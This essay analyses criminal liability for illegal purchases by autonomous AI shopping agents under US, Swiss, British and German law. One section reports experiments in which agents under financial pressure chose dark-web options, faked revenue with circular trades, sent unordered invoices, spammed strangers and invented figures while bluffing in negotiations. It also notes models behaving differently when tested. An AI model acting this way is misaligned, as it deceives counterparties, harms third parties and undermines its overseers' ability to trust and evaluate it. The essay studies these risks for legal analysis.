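In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program from a computer at MIT that copied itself from machine to machine over the early internet. It got in by guessing passwords and exploiting flaws in common software. Morris had meant it to spread quietly, but it copied itself far faster than he expected and crashed computers at universities and military sites across the country. A jury convicted him, and a federal appeals court, the Second Circuit, upheld the conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991). The courts treated the break-ins as his acts even though he had not chosen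 the individual machines and gave the program no instructions after releasing it.

Perplexity's users ask its software to act in Amazon's store, but the owners of the computers infected by Morris's worm had not asked for anything and did not know the worm was there. Yet their computers did most of the breaking in, since each infected machine attacked the next. If responsibility depended only on whose computer sent the request, those owners would have been the intruders, and Morris would have been responsible for little more than the first few machines. So the location of the software can't be the whole reason for the result in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, and the user's instruction must matter too.

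A deployer who gives an agent a budget and leaves it running has given an instruction, like the Comet user, and walked away, like Morris. Either comparison makes the agent's orders his own. Morris had also written the worm, so he was both developer and deployer, as one person was in St. Gallen. Where they are different people, *Amazon v. Perplexity* is the better guide, and it supports treating the purchase as the deployer's act.

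### The innocent agent

English lawyers usually trace the innocent-agent doctrine to *R v Michael* (1840), although earlier poisoning cases had used the same idea. Catherine Michael, who wanted to kill her baby son, gave his nurse a bottle of laudanum, an opium mixture, told her it was medicine and asked her to give him a teaspoonful every night. The nurse thought he didn't need it and left the bottle on the mantelpiece. Some days later the nurse's five-year-old took it down and gave the baby a fatal dose. The judges upheld Michael's murder conviction, reasoning that the child's act was in law as much Michael's as if she had given the poison herself.

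The case is similar to the situation with modern software because the intermediary Michael chose did not follow her instructions, and the one who killed the baby had received none. The judges still attributed the act to her. But she had wanted the baby to die, so the case is no authority for blaming someone when an intermediary does something that nobody wanted.

American law has two differently worded versions of the rule. Under section 2.06(2)(a) of the Model Penal Code, a defendant is accountable for conduct if he "causes an innocent or irresponsible person to engage in such conduct". The Code defines a person as a human being or, where relevant, a corporation or association, so a program doesn't qualify. A judge could read "person" to include software, but the rule of lenity weighs against expanding a criminal statute in this way.

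Section 2(b) of the federal criminal code, by contrast, covers anyone who "willfully causes an act to be done" that would be a federal offence if he or another person had performed it directly. The section requires only an act and someone who willfully caused it, so its plain wording applies whether a clerk, a child or a program carried out the act.

German law is closer to the Model Penal Code. Section 25 of the German criminal code punishes anyone who commits an offence himself or "through another", and German lawyers read "another" as another human being. They justify the rule by the control that the person behind the offence has over the intermediary, usually because he knows something the intermediary doesn't. Even apart from the wording, that justification fits purchasing agents badly. In the cheap-medicine purchase, the agent has processed the listing and the deployer has never seen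 it. The wording of ordinary fraud also requires a human, because a person must be deceived, so in 1986 German legislators added a separate offence of computer fraud. The Swiss code has no general provision on acting through another, but Swiss courts accept the doctrine.

A German or American deployer does not escape liability on this ground, because a program can still be a tool even if it does not count as "another". The German deployer commits the offence himself, and the Model Penal Code also makes people liable for their own conduct. Lagioia and Sartor called the Random Darknet Shopper an innocent agent, and the criminal lawyer Gabriel Hallevy based one of his models of AI crime on the same idea, but in most places treating the program as a tool would make the same person liable more simply. The purchases would be nobody's act only if a court decided that an agent was too independent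 to be a tool while the statute still required a human intermediary. The Ninth Circuit's language makes that unlikely for now.

A further difficulty arises if the software recognises a listing as ecstasy and buys it anyway. A human who did that would not be an innocent agent. He would ordinarily be the main offender, and the person who sent him would be an accomplice. But a person can be an accomplice only to someone else's offence, and a program cannot commit one. The sensible answer is to keep treating the deployer as the buyer, whatever the software may be said to have understood.

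Either route attributes the act to the person behind the software without changing his state of mind. The court examines that person's state of mind, and what the offence requires of it is a separate question. The Model Penal Code's rule applies only to a defendant who already has the culpability that the offence requires, and the federal rule applies only to someone who acts wilfully. If Catherine Michael had honestly believed the bottle held medicine, the same chain of events would have led from her act to the baby's death, but she would not have been guilty of murder.

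### When the agent hires a courier

A purchasing agent can also hire a person, for example by booking a courier through a delivery app to collect a parcel of ecstasy from a locker and telling him it contains vitamins. If the courier believes this, he is an innocent person in the Model Penal Code's sense, and a deployer who knows what is in the parcel has caused him to carry it, with the software only the means of hiring him. Because the courier is a person, the innocent-agent doctrine is easier to apply here than when software acts alone.

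Few buyers carry drugs over a border themselves. The seller posts the parcel, and customs and mail staff move it without knowing what it contains. A deployer who knowingly orders pills from abroad causes those workers to bring them in, even if a program filled in the order form.

A courier who knows what he is carrying is guilty in his own right. A deployer who wanted the drugs is also guilty, as the buyer or as an accomplice, but one who knew nothing is not, and the courier's knowledge is not attributed to him. Prosecutors would also struggle to charge a conspiracy in the second case, because a conspiracy is an agreement between people, and the courier took the job from a program whose deployer was unaware of it.

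A courier who doesn't know he is carrying drugs might open the parcel on the way and decide to sell them himself. English courts generally treat an adult's free and informed choice as his alone. In *R v Kennedy* (2007), the House of Lords quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin for a friend, because the friend had chosen to inject it. On the same principle, the courier's sales would be his own crime. The deployer would still be liable for his own conduct up to then, which might amount to attempted possession of the drugs.

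Software doesn't break the chain of causation in this way. The rule in *Kennedy* rests on respect for an adult's freedom to make his own decisions, and no court treats a program as having that freedom. A deployer therefore has a better argument that the chain is broken when a human intermediary departs from instructions than when a software agent does, even if both were equally hard to predict.

### Possession without touching the goods

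Possession requires control and knowledge, and neither requires physical contact. In *Henderson v. United States* (2015), the US Supreme Court said that a person without physical custody of a thing constructively possesses it if they have the "power and intent to exercise control" over it. English drugs law similarly treats a defendant as possessing goods that are in someone else's custody but subject to the defendant's control.

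When an agent buys drugs, possession could begin at the order, at dispatch or at delivery. The order is hard to defend as the starting point, because no particular tablets belong to the buyer yet and the seller may take the bitcoin and send nothing. A deployer who meant to buy drugs may still be guilty of an attempt at that stage.

Once the seller posts the parcel, specific tablets are on their way to a specific address. The buyer usually still has no control over them, because he can't open or stop the parcel. He may have some control if the carrier lets him redirect the parcel or have it held for collection, and an agent with access to the tracking account could do that for him. A prosecutor could argue that he possesses the parcel from then on, but that would be awkward if customs officers have already taken it, and an attempt charge would be simpler.

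The analysis usually starts with delivery, and the buyer need not be there. The English Court of Appeal decided in *R v Peaston* (1979) that a man who had ordered amphetamine by post possessed it once the envelope came through the letterbox of the house where he rented a room. He did not yet know it had arrived, but it was enough that he had arranged for it to come. Section 2.01 of the Model Penal Code leads to much the same result, since it treats possession as an act if the possessor "knowingly procured" the goods. A householder who receives drugs that neither he nor his agent ordered does not possess them until he learns what has come.

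Under *Peaston*, whose order it was also matters for possession. If the agent's order is the deployer's own, a deployer who told it to buy ecstasy possesses the tablets when they are delivered to his home. If it is not, he possesses them only when he finds them. An unread entry in the agent's activity log does not give him knowledge of the tablets.

Digital goods, such as the Shopper's passport scan, avoid the delay of postal delivery because an agent can order, pay for and download a file within seconds. A file saved on the deployer's computer is under his control at once, so by the time he looks at what the agent did, every element of the offence except his knowledge may already be present.

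### The four purchases

In the instructed purchase, the deployer asked for ecstasy and the agent bought it, so the order is his on either route, except where the innocent-agent rule requires a human intermediary. It hardly matters that he never saw a listing. He may be guilty of an attempt when the agent pays. If the tablets come from abroad, he also causes the import, and he possesses them on delivery even if he is on holiday.

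The random purchase is also the deployer's act, just as a man who fires into a crowd cannot excuse himself by saying he didn't choose whom to hit. Possession is less clear, because the deployer arranged for a parcel to come but may not have meant to "knowingly procure" ecstasy when most of the listings were for something else. American prosecutors would probably prefer to rely on what he did after opening the box, as they could have done with Weisskopf and Smoljo.

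The householder in the cheap-medicine purchase bought the sleeping tablets too, even though the agent chose them, just as she would have if she had clicked on the wrong listing herself. Her defence is that she did not know what she was getting. That defence becomes weaker once the packet arrives with the name of a prescription drug on the front and she puts it in the bathroom cabinet.

The dormitory purchase is harder to fit under either route. The deployer asked for necessities, and the agent bought ecstasy after a series of inferences that nobody could have foreseen. One could say that the purchase was his act but he had no guilty mind, or that the result was too remote from anything he did to be his act. I think the first description is better, because he funded the agent, set it running and had the goods sent to his address. The choice makes no practical difference for ecstasy, since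 he is not guilty either way unless he keeps the tablets after finding them.

Whether the purchase counts as the deployer's own act would matter for an offence of strict liability. In *R v Deyemi* (2007), two men had a stun gun that looked like a torch and said they had believed it was one. The Court of Appeal held that this was no defence, because the English ban on possessing such weapons does not depend on knowing what they are. An agent looking for cheap torches for a dormitory could easily order a disguised stun gun from an unfamiliar site. If the order counts as the deployer's own, *Peaston* suggests that he possesses the weapon as soon as the parcel arrives, before anyone has opened it.

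## What the deployer must have known

Strict liability of the kind applied in *Deyemi* is unusual. For most illegal goods, a prosecutor who has shown that the agent's order was the deployer's own act must still prove the state of mind that the offence requires. That requirement varies enough between countries that a deployer could be guilty in Switzerland for a purchase that would not make them guilty in the United States.

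### Knowledge in American drug law

Three federal statutes cover most of the drug offences a purchasing agent could involve its deployer in. Section 844 of title 21 of the US Code makes it unlawful "knowingly or intentionally to possess a controlled substance" without a valid prescription. A controlled substance is a drug on one of five government lists, called schedules. Section 841 requires the same mental state for possession with intent to distribute, and section 960 requires it for importing. None of the three mentions recklessness, so a deployer who saw a real chance that ecstasy would arrive and went ahead anyway has not committed any of these offences on that ground alone. The Model Penal Code's default of recklessness does not apply either, because it covers only offences that name no mental state.

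In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government had to prove that Stephen McFadden knew he was dealing with a regulated substance. He had sold "bath salts", stimulants that a 1986 statute treats as controlled drugs because they closely resemble drugs on the schedules. The appeals court had thought it enough that he meant people to consume them, but all nine justices disagreed and sent the case back.

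Prosecutors can prove knowledge in two ways, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOTUS clarifies the knowledge requirement applicable to prosecutions* (2015). They can show that the defendant knew the substance was controlled, or that he knew the specific features that bring it under the law. For an ordinary scheduled drug, the second way means showing that he knew what the drug was.

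A deployer who tells his agent to find "something illegal for the party" has the required knowledge in the first way, even though he could not name the drug. The householder who wanted cheap sleeping tablets has it in the second way once she reads "zolpidem" on the box and keeps it. Before she reads the label, she has no guilty knowledge. Zolpidem, a common sleeping drug, is on the federal schedules, although few prosecutors would pursue a case over a single packet. The deployer in the random purchase is in between. He knows that one listing in five is a drug, but he does not know what is in the box he received.

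### Wilful blindness

Deployers could easily evade these statutes if they could stay innocent by never opening their post. American courts dealt with this problem long before autonomous purchasing agents existed. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a stranger paid a man $100 to drive a car from Mexico into the United States. The driver noticed an odd empty space in the boot and did not investigate. Customs officers found 110 pounds of marijuana in it, and the Ninth Circuit upheld his conviction for knowingly importing and possessing the drug.

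The modern test for willful blindness comes from a civil patent case, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). A Hong Kong company copied a French rival's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court borrowed the doctrine from criminal law and treated the company as knowing of the patent. Under the Court's test, which federal courts now also use in criminal trials, the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must take "deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact". Recklessness and negligence are not enough.

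The random purchase fails the first requirement because 20% is not a high probability. A possession charge concerns a particular parcel, so a prosecutor could not meet the requirement by pointing to the 93% chance that twelve weekly orders include at least one drug. Similarly, a builder who puts up a hundred skyscrapers can be nearly certain that somebody will die, but no court would find that he knowingly killed the particular worker who fell.

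The second requirement, that the deployer acted in order to stay ignorant, is just as hard for prosecutors to meet, because people use agents to save time. Someone who sets an agent running and goes on holiday has not acted for that purpose. Prosecutors have a much stronger argument against someone who reads a report that the agent has bought pills, switches off the reports and lets the orders continue. The argument would also be strong against a man who chose a market where nearly everything on sale is a drug, and who used an agent so that he could say he never saw the listings. The same software and settings could be innocent in one case and incriminating in another, depending on why the deployer chose them.

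The Model Penal Code's standard is looser. Under section 2.02(7), a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless he actually believes it does not exist. The section does not require deliberate steps to avoid learning the fact, so a state court that follows the Code could convict the man with the drug-market agent without examining why he delegated.

### Conditional intent in Switzerland

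Article 12 of the Swiss Criminal Code normally requires intention for serious offences, but paragraph 2 defines intention to include the person who "regards the realisation of the act as being possible and accepts this". It sets no threshold of high probability. This form of intention, called conditional intent or *dolus eventualis*, is also recognised by German courts. It covers much of what American lawyers would call recklessness, so an offence that requires intention covers more conduct in Switzerland than a similarly worded one in New York.

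Someone who sees the danger but trusts that nothing will come of it lacks conditional intent and is only negligent, and the Swiss narcotics statute does not punish negligent buying. Someone with conditional intent may have foreseen the same danger, so the difference lies in an inner attitude that no judge can observe. Swiss courts infer that attitude from outward facts, such as the size of the risk the person knew about, how badly they neglected their duty of care, and their reasons for acting.

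A low chance on each occasion does not rule out acceptance. In a 1999 decision on HIV, the Swiss Federal Supreme Court held that an infected man who had unprotected sex without telling his partners could act with conditional intent. The chance of infection from any one encounter was small, but he knew that each one could infect his partner. The risk in that case was to a person's life and health, which makes it easier to infer that ignoring it meant accepting it, but the reasoning carries over naturally to a program that draws a listing every week.

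A Swiss court would therefore probably find that the deployer in the random purchase case intended to acquire ecstasy. He knew that the market sold drugs, let the agent choose from those listings and kept paying. He may have hoped it would buy something else, but a person can accept a result he would rather avoid. He would have a better defence if he had excluded the drug listings and the agent had bought ecstasy that a seller had put in the wrong category, since the exclusion is evidence that he trusted the agent not to buy drugs. The householder who wanted sleeping tablets is in a much stronger position, because she cannot have accepted the purchase of a prescription drug if the possibility never occurred to her.

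### Reason to suspect in Britain

British drug law comes closer to punishing carelessness. Under the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971, the prosecution must prove that the defendant possessed the drug, which includes proving that he knew he had something. In *R v McNamara* (1988), police stopped a motorcyclist carrying a box of cannabis resin, and he said he thought it held pornographic or pirated videos. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction, holding that he possessed the drug because he controlled the box and knew there was something inside.

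The defendant must then rely on section 28, which gives him a defence if he "neither knew of nor suspected nor had reason to suspect" the relevant fact. Mistaking one controlled drug for another is no defence. The Act puts the burden of proof on him, but the House of Lords read it down in *R v Lambert* (2001), so he need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue. The prosecution must then disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt.

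The last limb matters most for purchasing agents because a person can have reason to suspect something without suspecting it, so a deployer who honestly never thought about drugs may still be guilty. The deployer in the random purchase plainly had reason to suspect what was in his parcels. The householder's case depends on the information she received. A cheap packet of sleeping tablets from a high-street brand would give her no reason for suspicion. A confirmation email from an overseas pharmacy that asked for no prescription might well, even if she never read it closely. It is less clear whether facts that only the agent processed count against her. The section concerns *her* reasons to suspect, and treating everything in an unread activity log as hers would nearly abolish the defence for anyone who uses an agent.

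British prosecutors usually charge illegal importing under section 170 of the Customs and Excise Management Act 1979, which covers a person "knowingly concerned" in evading an import ban. Carelessness is not enough, so if they cannot prove importation, they might still win a conviction for possessing the same tablets.

### Offences that need no guilty mind

British firearms law gives a careless or unlucky deployer no defence comparable to section 28. The Firearms Act 1968 requires a certificate for most guns and bans some weapons outright, and the courts apply both rules strictly. In *R v Howells* (1977), a man owned a revolver that he believed was an antique and so exempt from the certificate requirement. It was a modern reproduction, and the Court of Appeal upheld his conviction. In *R v Steele* (1993), the defendant had no defence even though he said that someone had just handed him a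 holdall and that he did not know it contained a sawn-off shotgun.

An agent buying old curiosities to furnish a pub could repeat Mr Howells's mistake. If a seller wrongly lists a revolver as Victorian, the agent, which cannot examine it, may buy it, and the landlord is guilty when it arrives. He would have to rely on the prosecutor's discretion or a lenient sentence. American federal law would treat him better. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man whose rifle could fire automatically, because the government had not been required to prove that he knew it could. The Court reasoned that ordinary people lawfully own guns, so owning one does not put them on notice that they may be committing a crime.

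Strict liability for drug possession is rare in the United States, but Washington State had it until 2021. Police there arrested Shannon Blake and found a small bag of methamphetamine in the coin pocket of her jeans. She said a friend had bought the jeans second-hand and given them to her. State law made possession a crime whether or not she knew about the bag, though it let her try to prove that her possession was unwitting. In *State v. Blake*, the state's supreme court struck down the statute, holding that legislators could not punish innocent and passive conduct in this way. The state has since made knowledge part of the offence. Under the old law, an agent's unrequested drug purchase would have been as hard a case as Blake's.

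### The four purchases compared

The table shows how the drug-possession rules would apply to an unopened parcel delivered to the deployer's home if a court treated the order as the deployer's own. In the cheap-medicine purchase, the drug is zolpidem, which all three countries control.

| Purchase | United States (federal) | Switzerland | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
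| Random | Probably not guilty, as one in five is not a high probability | Probably guilty through conditional intent | Guilty, as he had reason to suspect drugs |
| Cheap medicine | Not guilty | Not guilty, unless she foresaw a prescription drug and accepted it | Depends on whether she had reason to suspect |
| Dormitory | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

The American answers are the most likely to change, because a deployer who opens the box and keeps the drug then has the knowledge that section 844 requires. Repeat orders can also change the answer. If the cheap-medicine agent reorders every month, from the second order onward the householder knows roughly what is coming and can no longer claim surprise.

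Swiss and British courts reach the same result in the random purchase, but they apply different tests. A Swiss judge has to find that the deployer accepted that the agent might buy drugs, while a British jury need only find that he had grounds to suspect it. The results would differ for a deployer who foolishly failed to notice what everyone knew about the market, because he would lack intent under Swiss law but have no defence in Britain.

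Nobody is guilty in the dormitory purchase because Abbott and Sarch stipulate that nobody could have foreseen it. In a real case, the lawyers would argue about whether the purchase was foreseeable and look for evidence of how agents had behaved before.

### How agents behave under pressure

The closest study to the subject is *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters, von Recum and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the Agentic Systems Lab at ETH Zurich for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. It reports three linked experiments covering 58 runs and about 53,000 decisions. In the first, agents ran small businesses that traded with one another in a simulated supply chain. Many of the businesses lost money because of ordinary coordination failures, and bankruptcies were common.

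In the second experiment, the agents used tools to recover the money. Financial pressure changed which tools they picked and how often they used them, and they often chose harmful options, including activity on the dark web. The third used a simulated checkout to test how readily agents that operate a web browser would complete a transaction when the page hid its illicit context. In December 2026 Hollbeck and colleagues repeated the experiments with 16 newer models, two of them "abliterated", meaning altered to remove their tendency to refuse requests.

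The second and third experiments are relevant to different parts of a criminal case. An agent that turns to a dark-web market because its business is failing, as in the second experiment, resembles a dishonest employee, and a firm that sets a profit target might foresee this behaviour. An agent that completes a disguised checkout, as in the third, resembles the householder's agent at the unlicensed pharmacy, which had no clear sign that anything was wrong. A firm that relied on its agent to refuse illegal purchases would learn from these experiments that the agent may choose to make one or may fail to recognise one.

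The results are not a reliable forecast of how real agents would behave. The researchers built the failing economy and supplied the harmful options, which partly explains how often the models chose badly. An agent restocking a kitchen has no losses to recover, and a real agent would have to find an illegal seller itself and get past payment checks. Some models also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, which could raise or lower the figures. The two altered models show what a deployer risks by using modified software, but they are poor evidence about products that developers sell with their safeguards intact.

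In *CoffeeBench* (2026), another simulation, six agents run a coffee supply chain for 90 simulated days. Under pressure to meet performance targets, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra devised circular trades, which pass goods or money around to make revenue or profit look larger. The trades needed a willing partner, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused to take part. So the risk depended on the target, the model, and the other agents in the market, and a deployer controls only the first two.

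Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test in which the company gave each of seven models $300 in real money, an unlocked computer and 72 hours, with the instruction "Make as much money as you can, starting now." Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 sent strangers 50 invoices totalling $12,350 for work they had not ordered. Its recorded reasoning considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive, then concluded that it was "a legitimate sales action". Another model, Grok 4.5, collected job seekers' email addresses from a public forum and sent them large numbers of offers. None of the seven earned anything from customers.

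These abuses involved selling, so they are weaker evidence of what an agent would buy. But they show that a lawful, bland instruction can lead to conduct its author would not have approved, even without a simulated economy that encourages it. The company voided the invoices and stopped both runs once it learned what the agents were doing, which in Qwen's case was after recipients of its emails complained.

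### When a warning becomes evidence

Juries decide whether a defendant knew of a risk partly from what people had told him and what he did next. Just Security compares three American cases, including that of Marjorie Knoller, who kept two large dogs with her husband in a San Francisco apartment building. The dogs had got out of control or threatened someone about thirty times, people had told her to muzzle and train them, and she admitted that she was not strong enough to hold them. After the dogs killed a neighbour, a jury convicted her of second-degree murder. The California Supreme Court later explained that this form of murder requires the defendant to be aware of endangering another person's life.

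Ford's executives had warnings too. Indiana prosecutors charged the company with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto fuel tank fire, arguing that Ford had known of the flaw and left it unfixed to save money. The jury acquitted the company. In the third case, a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" against the car company, but charged the backup driver, who had been streaming video instead of watching the road.

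Knoller received warnings about her own two dogs, in her own building, over many months. The equivalent for a deployer is a record of his own agent's behaviour, such as an earlier parcel of illegal goods, a seller's complaint or an alert he dismissed. A conference paper about other models in an invented economy is much weaker evidence, and it proves awareness only if the deployer or his staff have read it. A compliance officer at a large retailer may find it hard to deny knowing about such research, but a student who installed a shopping assistant last week probably doesn't know about it.

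Bottleneck Labs had run an earlier version of its experiment, which by its own account produced "fairly destructive behavior", and then repeated it with more models, so it could not have claimed to be unaware of the risk. Recklessness also requires that the risk be unjustifiable. A company that watches its agents and uses its power to stop them can argue that the risk was justified, but a deployer who ignored the complaints and left the same agents running could not.

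All three of those prosecutions were for deaths, and homicide law covers defendants who ignored a known danger, while American drug possession law does not. Proof that a deployer knew his agent sometimes bought illegal goods would not establish the knowledge a federal prosecutor needs, unless the agent did it so often that the next illegal purchase was highly probable. The same proof would help a prosecutor far more in Switzerland, as evidence that the deployer thought the purchase possible, and in Britain, as evidence that he had reason to suspect it.

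### Recklessness in the decision to deploy

Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, would give this evidence more weight. They look for a guilty mind in the people who release the software, not in the software itself. They argue that a court should focus on the decision to deploy rather than the moment of harm, when no human may have been paying attention. On their account, a person who knew at deployment that the system might behave unpredictably in a sensitive setting, and released it without adequate safeguards, may have been reckless even without foreseeing the exact harm.

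They support this with two experiments. In one, agents kept pursuing their goals through a series of failures and worked out new approaches without human correction. In the other, pairs of agents negotiated a hundred deals. Every pair reached agreement, but the agents also bluffed, inventing budget ceilings and costs that were not in their instructions. Gervais and Nay argue that such findings reduce the room for "plausible denial", though they do not claim that the behaviour amounts to machine intent. A deployer who knows that agents adapt to get past obstacles cannot easily describe the adaptation as a freak accident. They expect courts to move from negligence towards recklessness as the evidence accumulates.

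The case for assessing recklessness at deployment is persuasive, because most deployers make their only real decision then. If a rule examined only the moment of purchase, there would usually be no human decision to judge. Assessing recklessness at deployment also avoids convicting people for bad luck, because someone who took sensible precautions was not reckless even if the agent later bought something illegal.

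A deployer can know that its agent might buy illegal goods without knowing that any particular purchase is illegal. Suppose an agent buys something illegal once in every 100,000 orders. A household that places 200 orders a year has a 0.2% chance of an illegal purchase that year, and no sensible jury would call it reckless to let the agent buy groceries. A firm that places five million orders a year should expect about fifty illegal ones. It can be practically certain that some will happen, but the chance for each order is still one in 100,000. The firm doesn't know that any given parcel contains contraband, so it does not knowingly possess it.

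Gervais and Nay answer that criminal law does not always require intent as to the precise harm. That is true of offences that a person can commit recklessly, and it works well for their main examples, which are finance, healthcare and dealings with children. But sections 844 and 960 require knowledge, and examining the deployer's state of mind at deployment doesn't change that requirement. A deployer who was reckless at deployment does not become a knowing possessor merely because the parcel later arrives.

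Wilful blindness is a second route to establishing the guilty mind. A court might infer it from a deployer's refusal to run available tests of how a system behaves under stress. That inference is reasonable against a company that cancelled a test because it expected bad results, but it goes too far if it covers everyone who never tested. *Global-Tech* requires deliberate action to avoid learning a fact and a belief that the fact is highly probable, and most people who skip a test meet neither requirement. Consumers could not run such tests anyway, since they have no way to put a shopping assistant through a thousand trial purchases before using it.

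### Punishing the risk itself

Because possession offences fit badly, Gervais and Nay also consider endangerment offences, which punish the creation of a danger whether or not any harm follows. The standard example, section 211.2 of the Model Penal Code, covers anyone who recklessly does something that puts, or may put, another person in danger of death or serious bodily injury. In 2023, the driver in the Tempe crash pleaded guilty to endangerment under Arizona law and received three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had to show what she was doing when she should have been watching, and it did not matter that the car had made the fatal error.

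An existing offence of recklessly endangering others would cover only a few illegal purchases. Tablets of unknown strength delivered to a dormitory full of teenagers could endanger someone's life, and so could a gun. Sleeping tablets that the deployer takes herself endanger nobody else, and a forged handbag or a scan of a passport puts no one in physical danger. Even where the goods are dangerous, the prosecutor must still prove that the deployer was reckless.

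Gervais and Nay suggest that legislatures could create a new offence of deploying inadequately controlled AI, which need not require physical injury. They warn that a broad version could discourage innovation, and they want criminal law to remain a backstop to civil liability and regulators' penalties. A narrow version would exclude most households, which have no test results and little control over the software. A business with incident reports on file could no longer defend itself by saying it had not known about a particular parcel, because it would have committed the offence when it chose to keep the agent running.

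## When the developer or the marketplace shares the blame

The offence of careless deployment that Gervais and Nay suggest would apply to whoever keeps a badly behaved agent running. But the developer decided which goods the agent would refuse, and the marketplace could have rejected the order. If prosecutors charge either of them today, the charge will usually be helping someone else commit a crime.

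### What an accomplice must intend

Under section 2(a) of the federal criminal code, anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, commands, induces or procures" a federal offence is punishable as though they had committed it themselves. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court explained that an accomplice must take an active step that furthers the offence and intend it to succeed. Justus Rosemond had gone with two others to sell a pound of marijuana. The buyers took it without paying, and somebody from the sellers' car fired at them as they ran. Prosecutors argued that Rosemond had either fired the gun or helped the person who did. The Court held that to convict him of helping, they had to prove he knew about the gun early enough to back out.

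The active step can be small and need only help with one part of the crime, so a developer whose software found the seller and filled in the order has easily done enough. Intent is harder to establish. In a footnote, the justices declined to say whether a gun shop owner who sells to a criminal "knowing but not caring how the gun will be used" has the necessary intent. A company that supplies shopping software to the public is much more like the shop owner than Rosemond.

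Two later cases, both civil, suggest that general suppliers are fairly safe. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding the group. They alleged that the companies knew its members used their services, did too little to remove them, and ran algorithms that recommended the group's posts. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the algorithms matched any kind of post with people likely to read it, and the companies had given the Islamic State no special help. The Court compared them to phone companies, which are not normally held responsible for drug deals arranged by phone.

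*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) is closer to a criminal case. A federal statute shields gun makers from most lawsuits, so Mexico had to show that the manufacturers had aided crimes by gun dealers, and the Court applied the criminal standard from section 2. Mexico alleged that the makers knew some dealers were supplying traffickers, kept selling to them through distributors, and designed some guns to appeal to Mexican cartels. The justices unanimously held that these allegations showed indifference rather than help. The makers had treated the bad dealers like any others, and lawful customers also bought the guns said to appeal to cartels.

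A supplier that knows about one customer's crimes is more likely to be held criminally responsible. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), a mail-order company sold a small-town doctor in South Carolina thousands of morphine tablets a month, far more than any practice could use. The Bureau of Narcotics had warned the company that convicted doctors were buying from it. The Supreme Court upheld the company's conviction for conspiracy because such large and steady sales of a restricted drug could support a finding that it had joined in the doctor's dealing.

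Accomplice liability also requires that someone else commit a crime. In the cheap-medicine purchase, the householder commits no federal possession offence until she learns what the tablets are and keeps them, so the developer cannot be her accomplice when the agent places the order. But the foreign pharmacy commits a crime by sending them. The federal statute on internet drug sales, section 841(h) of title 21, lists as an example of a violation "serving as an agent, intermediary, or other entity" that uses the internet to bring buyer and seller together unlawfully. Congress wrote this in 2008 with rogue pharmacies and their helpers in mind, but the wording fits a shopping service well. The statute exempts search tools, and services that carry or store messages without selecting the content. A purchasing agent selects the seller and pays it, so its developer could hardly rely on that exemption.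 The developer could still argue that it did not know, because the section covers only people who act "knowingly or intentionally".

The developer might also argue that it acted for the buyer. In *Abuelhawa v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a man who phoned his dealer to buy cocaine for himself had not facilitated the dealer's felony, partly because Congress punishes buyers much more lightly than sellers. New York courts similarly refuse to convict someone of selling drugs if he only fetched them for a buyer. This argument is much stronger for a developer that charges its users a subscription than for one that takes a commission from sellers and so earns more when they sell more.

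### Helping without wanting the crime

Some legal systems punish helpers who do not share the criminal's aim. New York's offence of criminal facilitation, in section 115.00 of its Penal Law, covers a person who believes it probable that he is aiding someone who intends to commit a crime, provides the means or opportunity, and in fact helps that person commit a felony. The basic offence is a misdemeanour, with heavier grades for helping with the worst felonies. The gun shop owner who knows but doesn't care would probably be guilty of this offence.

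A developer would be harder to hold liable. The customer must intend a crime, which excludes the cheap-medicine and dormitory purchases, and the crime must be a felony, which usually excludes buying a tablet or two for personal use. The developer must also think it probable that a particular customer intends such a crime, and knowing that one user in ten thousand is a dealer does not make it probable that any given user is one.

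English law goes further. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959), a weighbridge operator at a colliery let a lorry leave although he knew its load was over the legal limit. The court convicted his employer of aiding the offence, and Mr Justice Devlin said that a man who sells a gun for use in a murder can be an accomplice even if he cares only about the profit. The Serious Crime Act 2007 added offences of assisting crime that apply even if the crime never happens. Section 46 covers someone who believes that one or more of several offences will be committed and that his act will help with one or more of them. On its face, that could cover a company that is practically certain some of its many customers will use its agent to buy drugs. Section 50 provides a defence for people who acted reasonably, and a developer with ordinary safeguards would presumably rely on it.

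German courts have also worried about criminalizing ordinary business. In 2000 the Federal Court of Justice considered the case of a bank employee who helped customers move money abroad anonymously to evade tax. It distinguished helpers who know that the customer's whole purpose is criminal from those who only think it possible. Helpers who only think it possible are normally not guilty, unless the risk was so obvious that they in effect chose to support someone intent on crime. This distinction protects the maker of a general shopping agent, even though conditional intent is otherwise enough to convict an accomplice in Germany.

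### Three developers

Suppose first that a developer sells a general shopping agent and a customer uses it for the instructed purchase. The agent does much more for the customer than Twitter did for the Islamic State, because it finds the dealer and pays. But the developer built it to buy goods of every kind, and *Taamneh* suggests that offering a service to everyone on the same terms does not show an intent to help the few who abuse it. If the developer also trained the agent to refuse drug orders and the customer got around the refusal, a prosecutor would have almost no case against the developer.

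Florida may test how far this protection goes. In spring 2026 its prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI after reading chat logs between ChatGPT and the gunman who killed two people at Florida State University in 2025. The investigation was still open some weeks later, when the state also filed a civil suit against the company, according to the Florida Attorney General's Office. The ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports that the state accuses the company of facilitating the shooting. Florida's rules on accomplices also require a conscious intent that the crime take place, and it is hard to see who at OpenAI could have had that intent.

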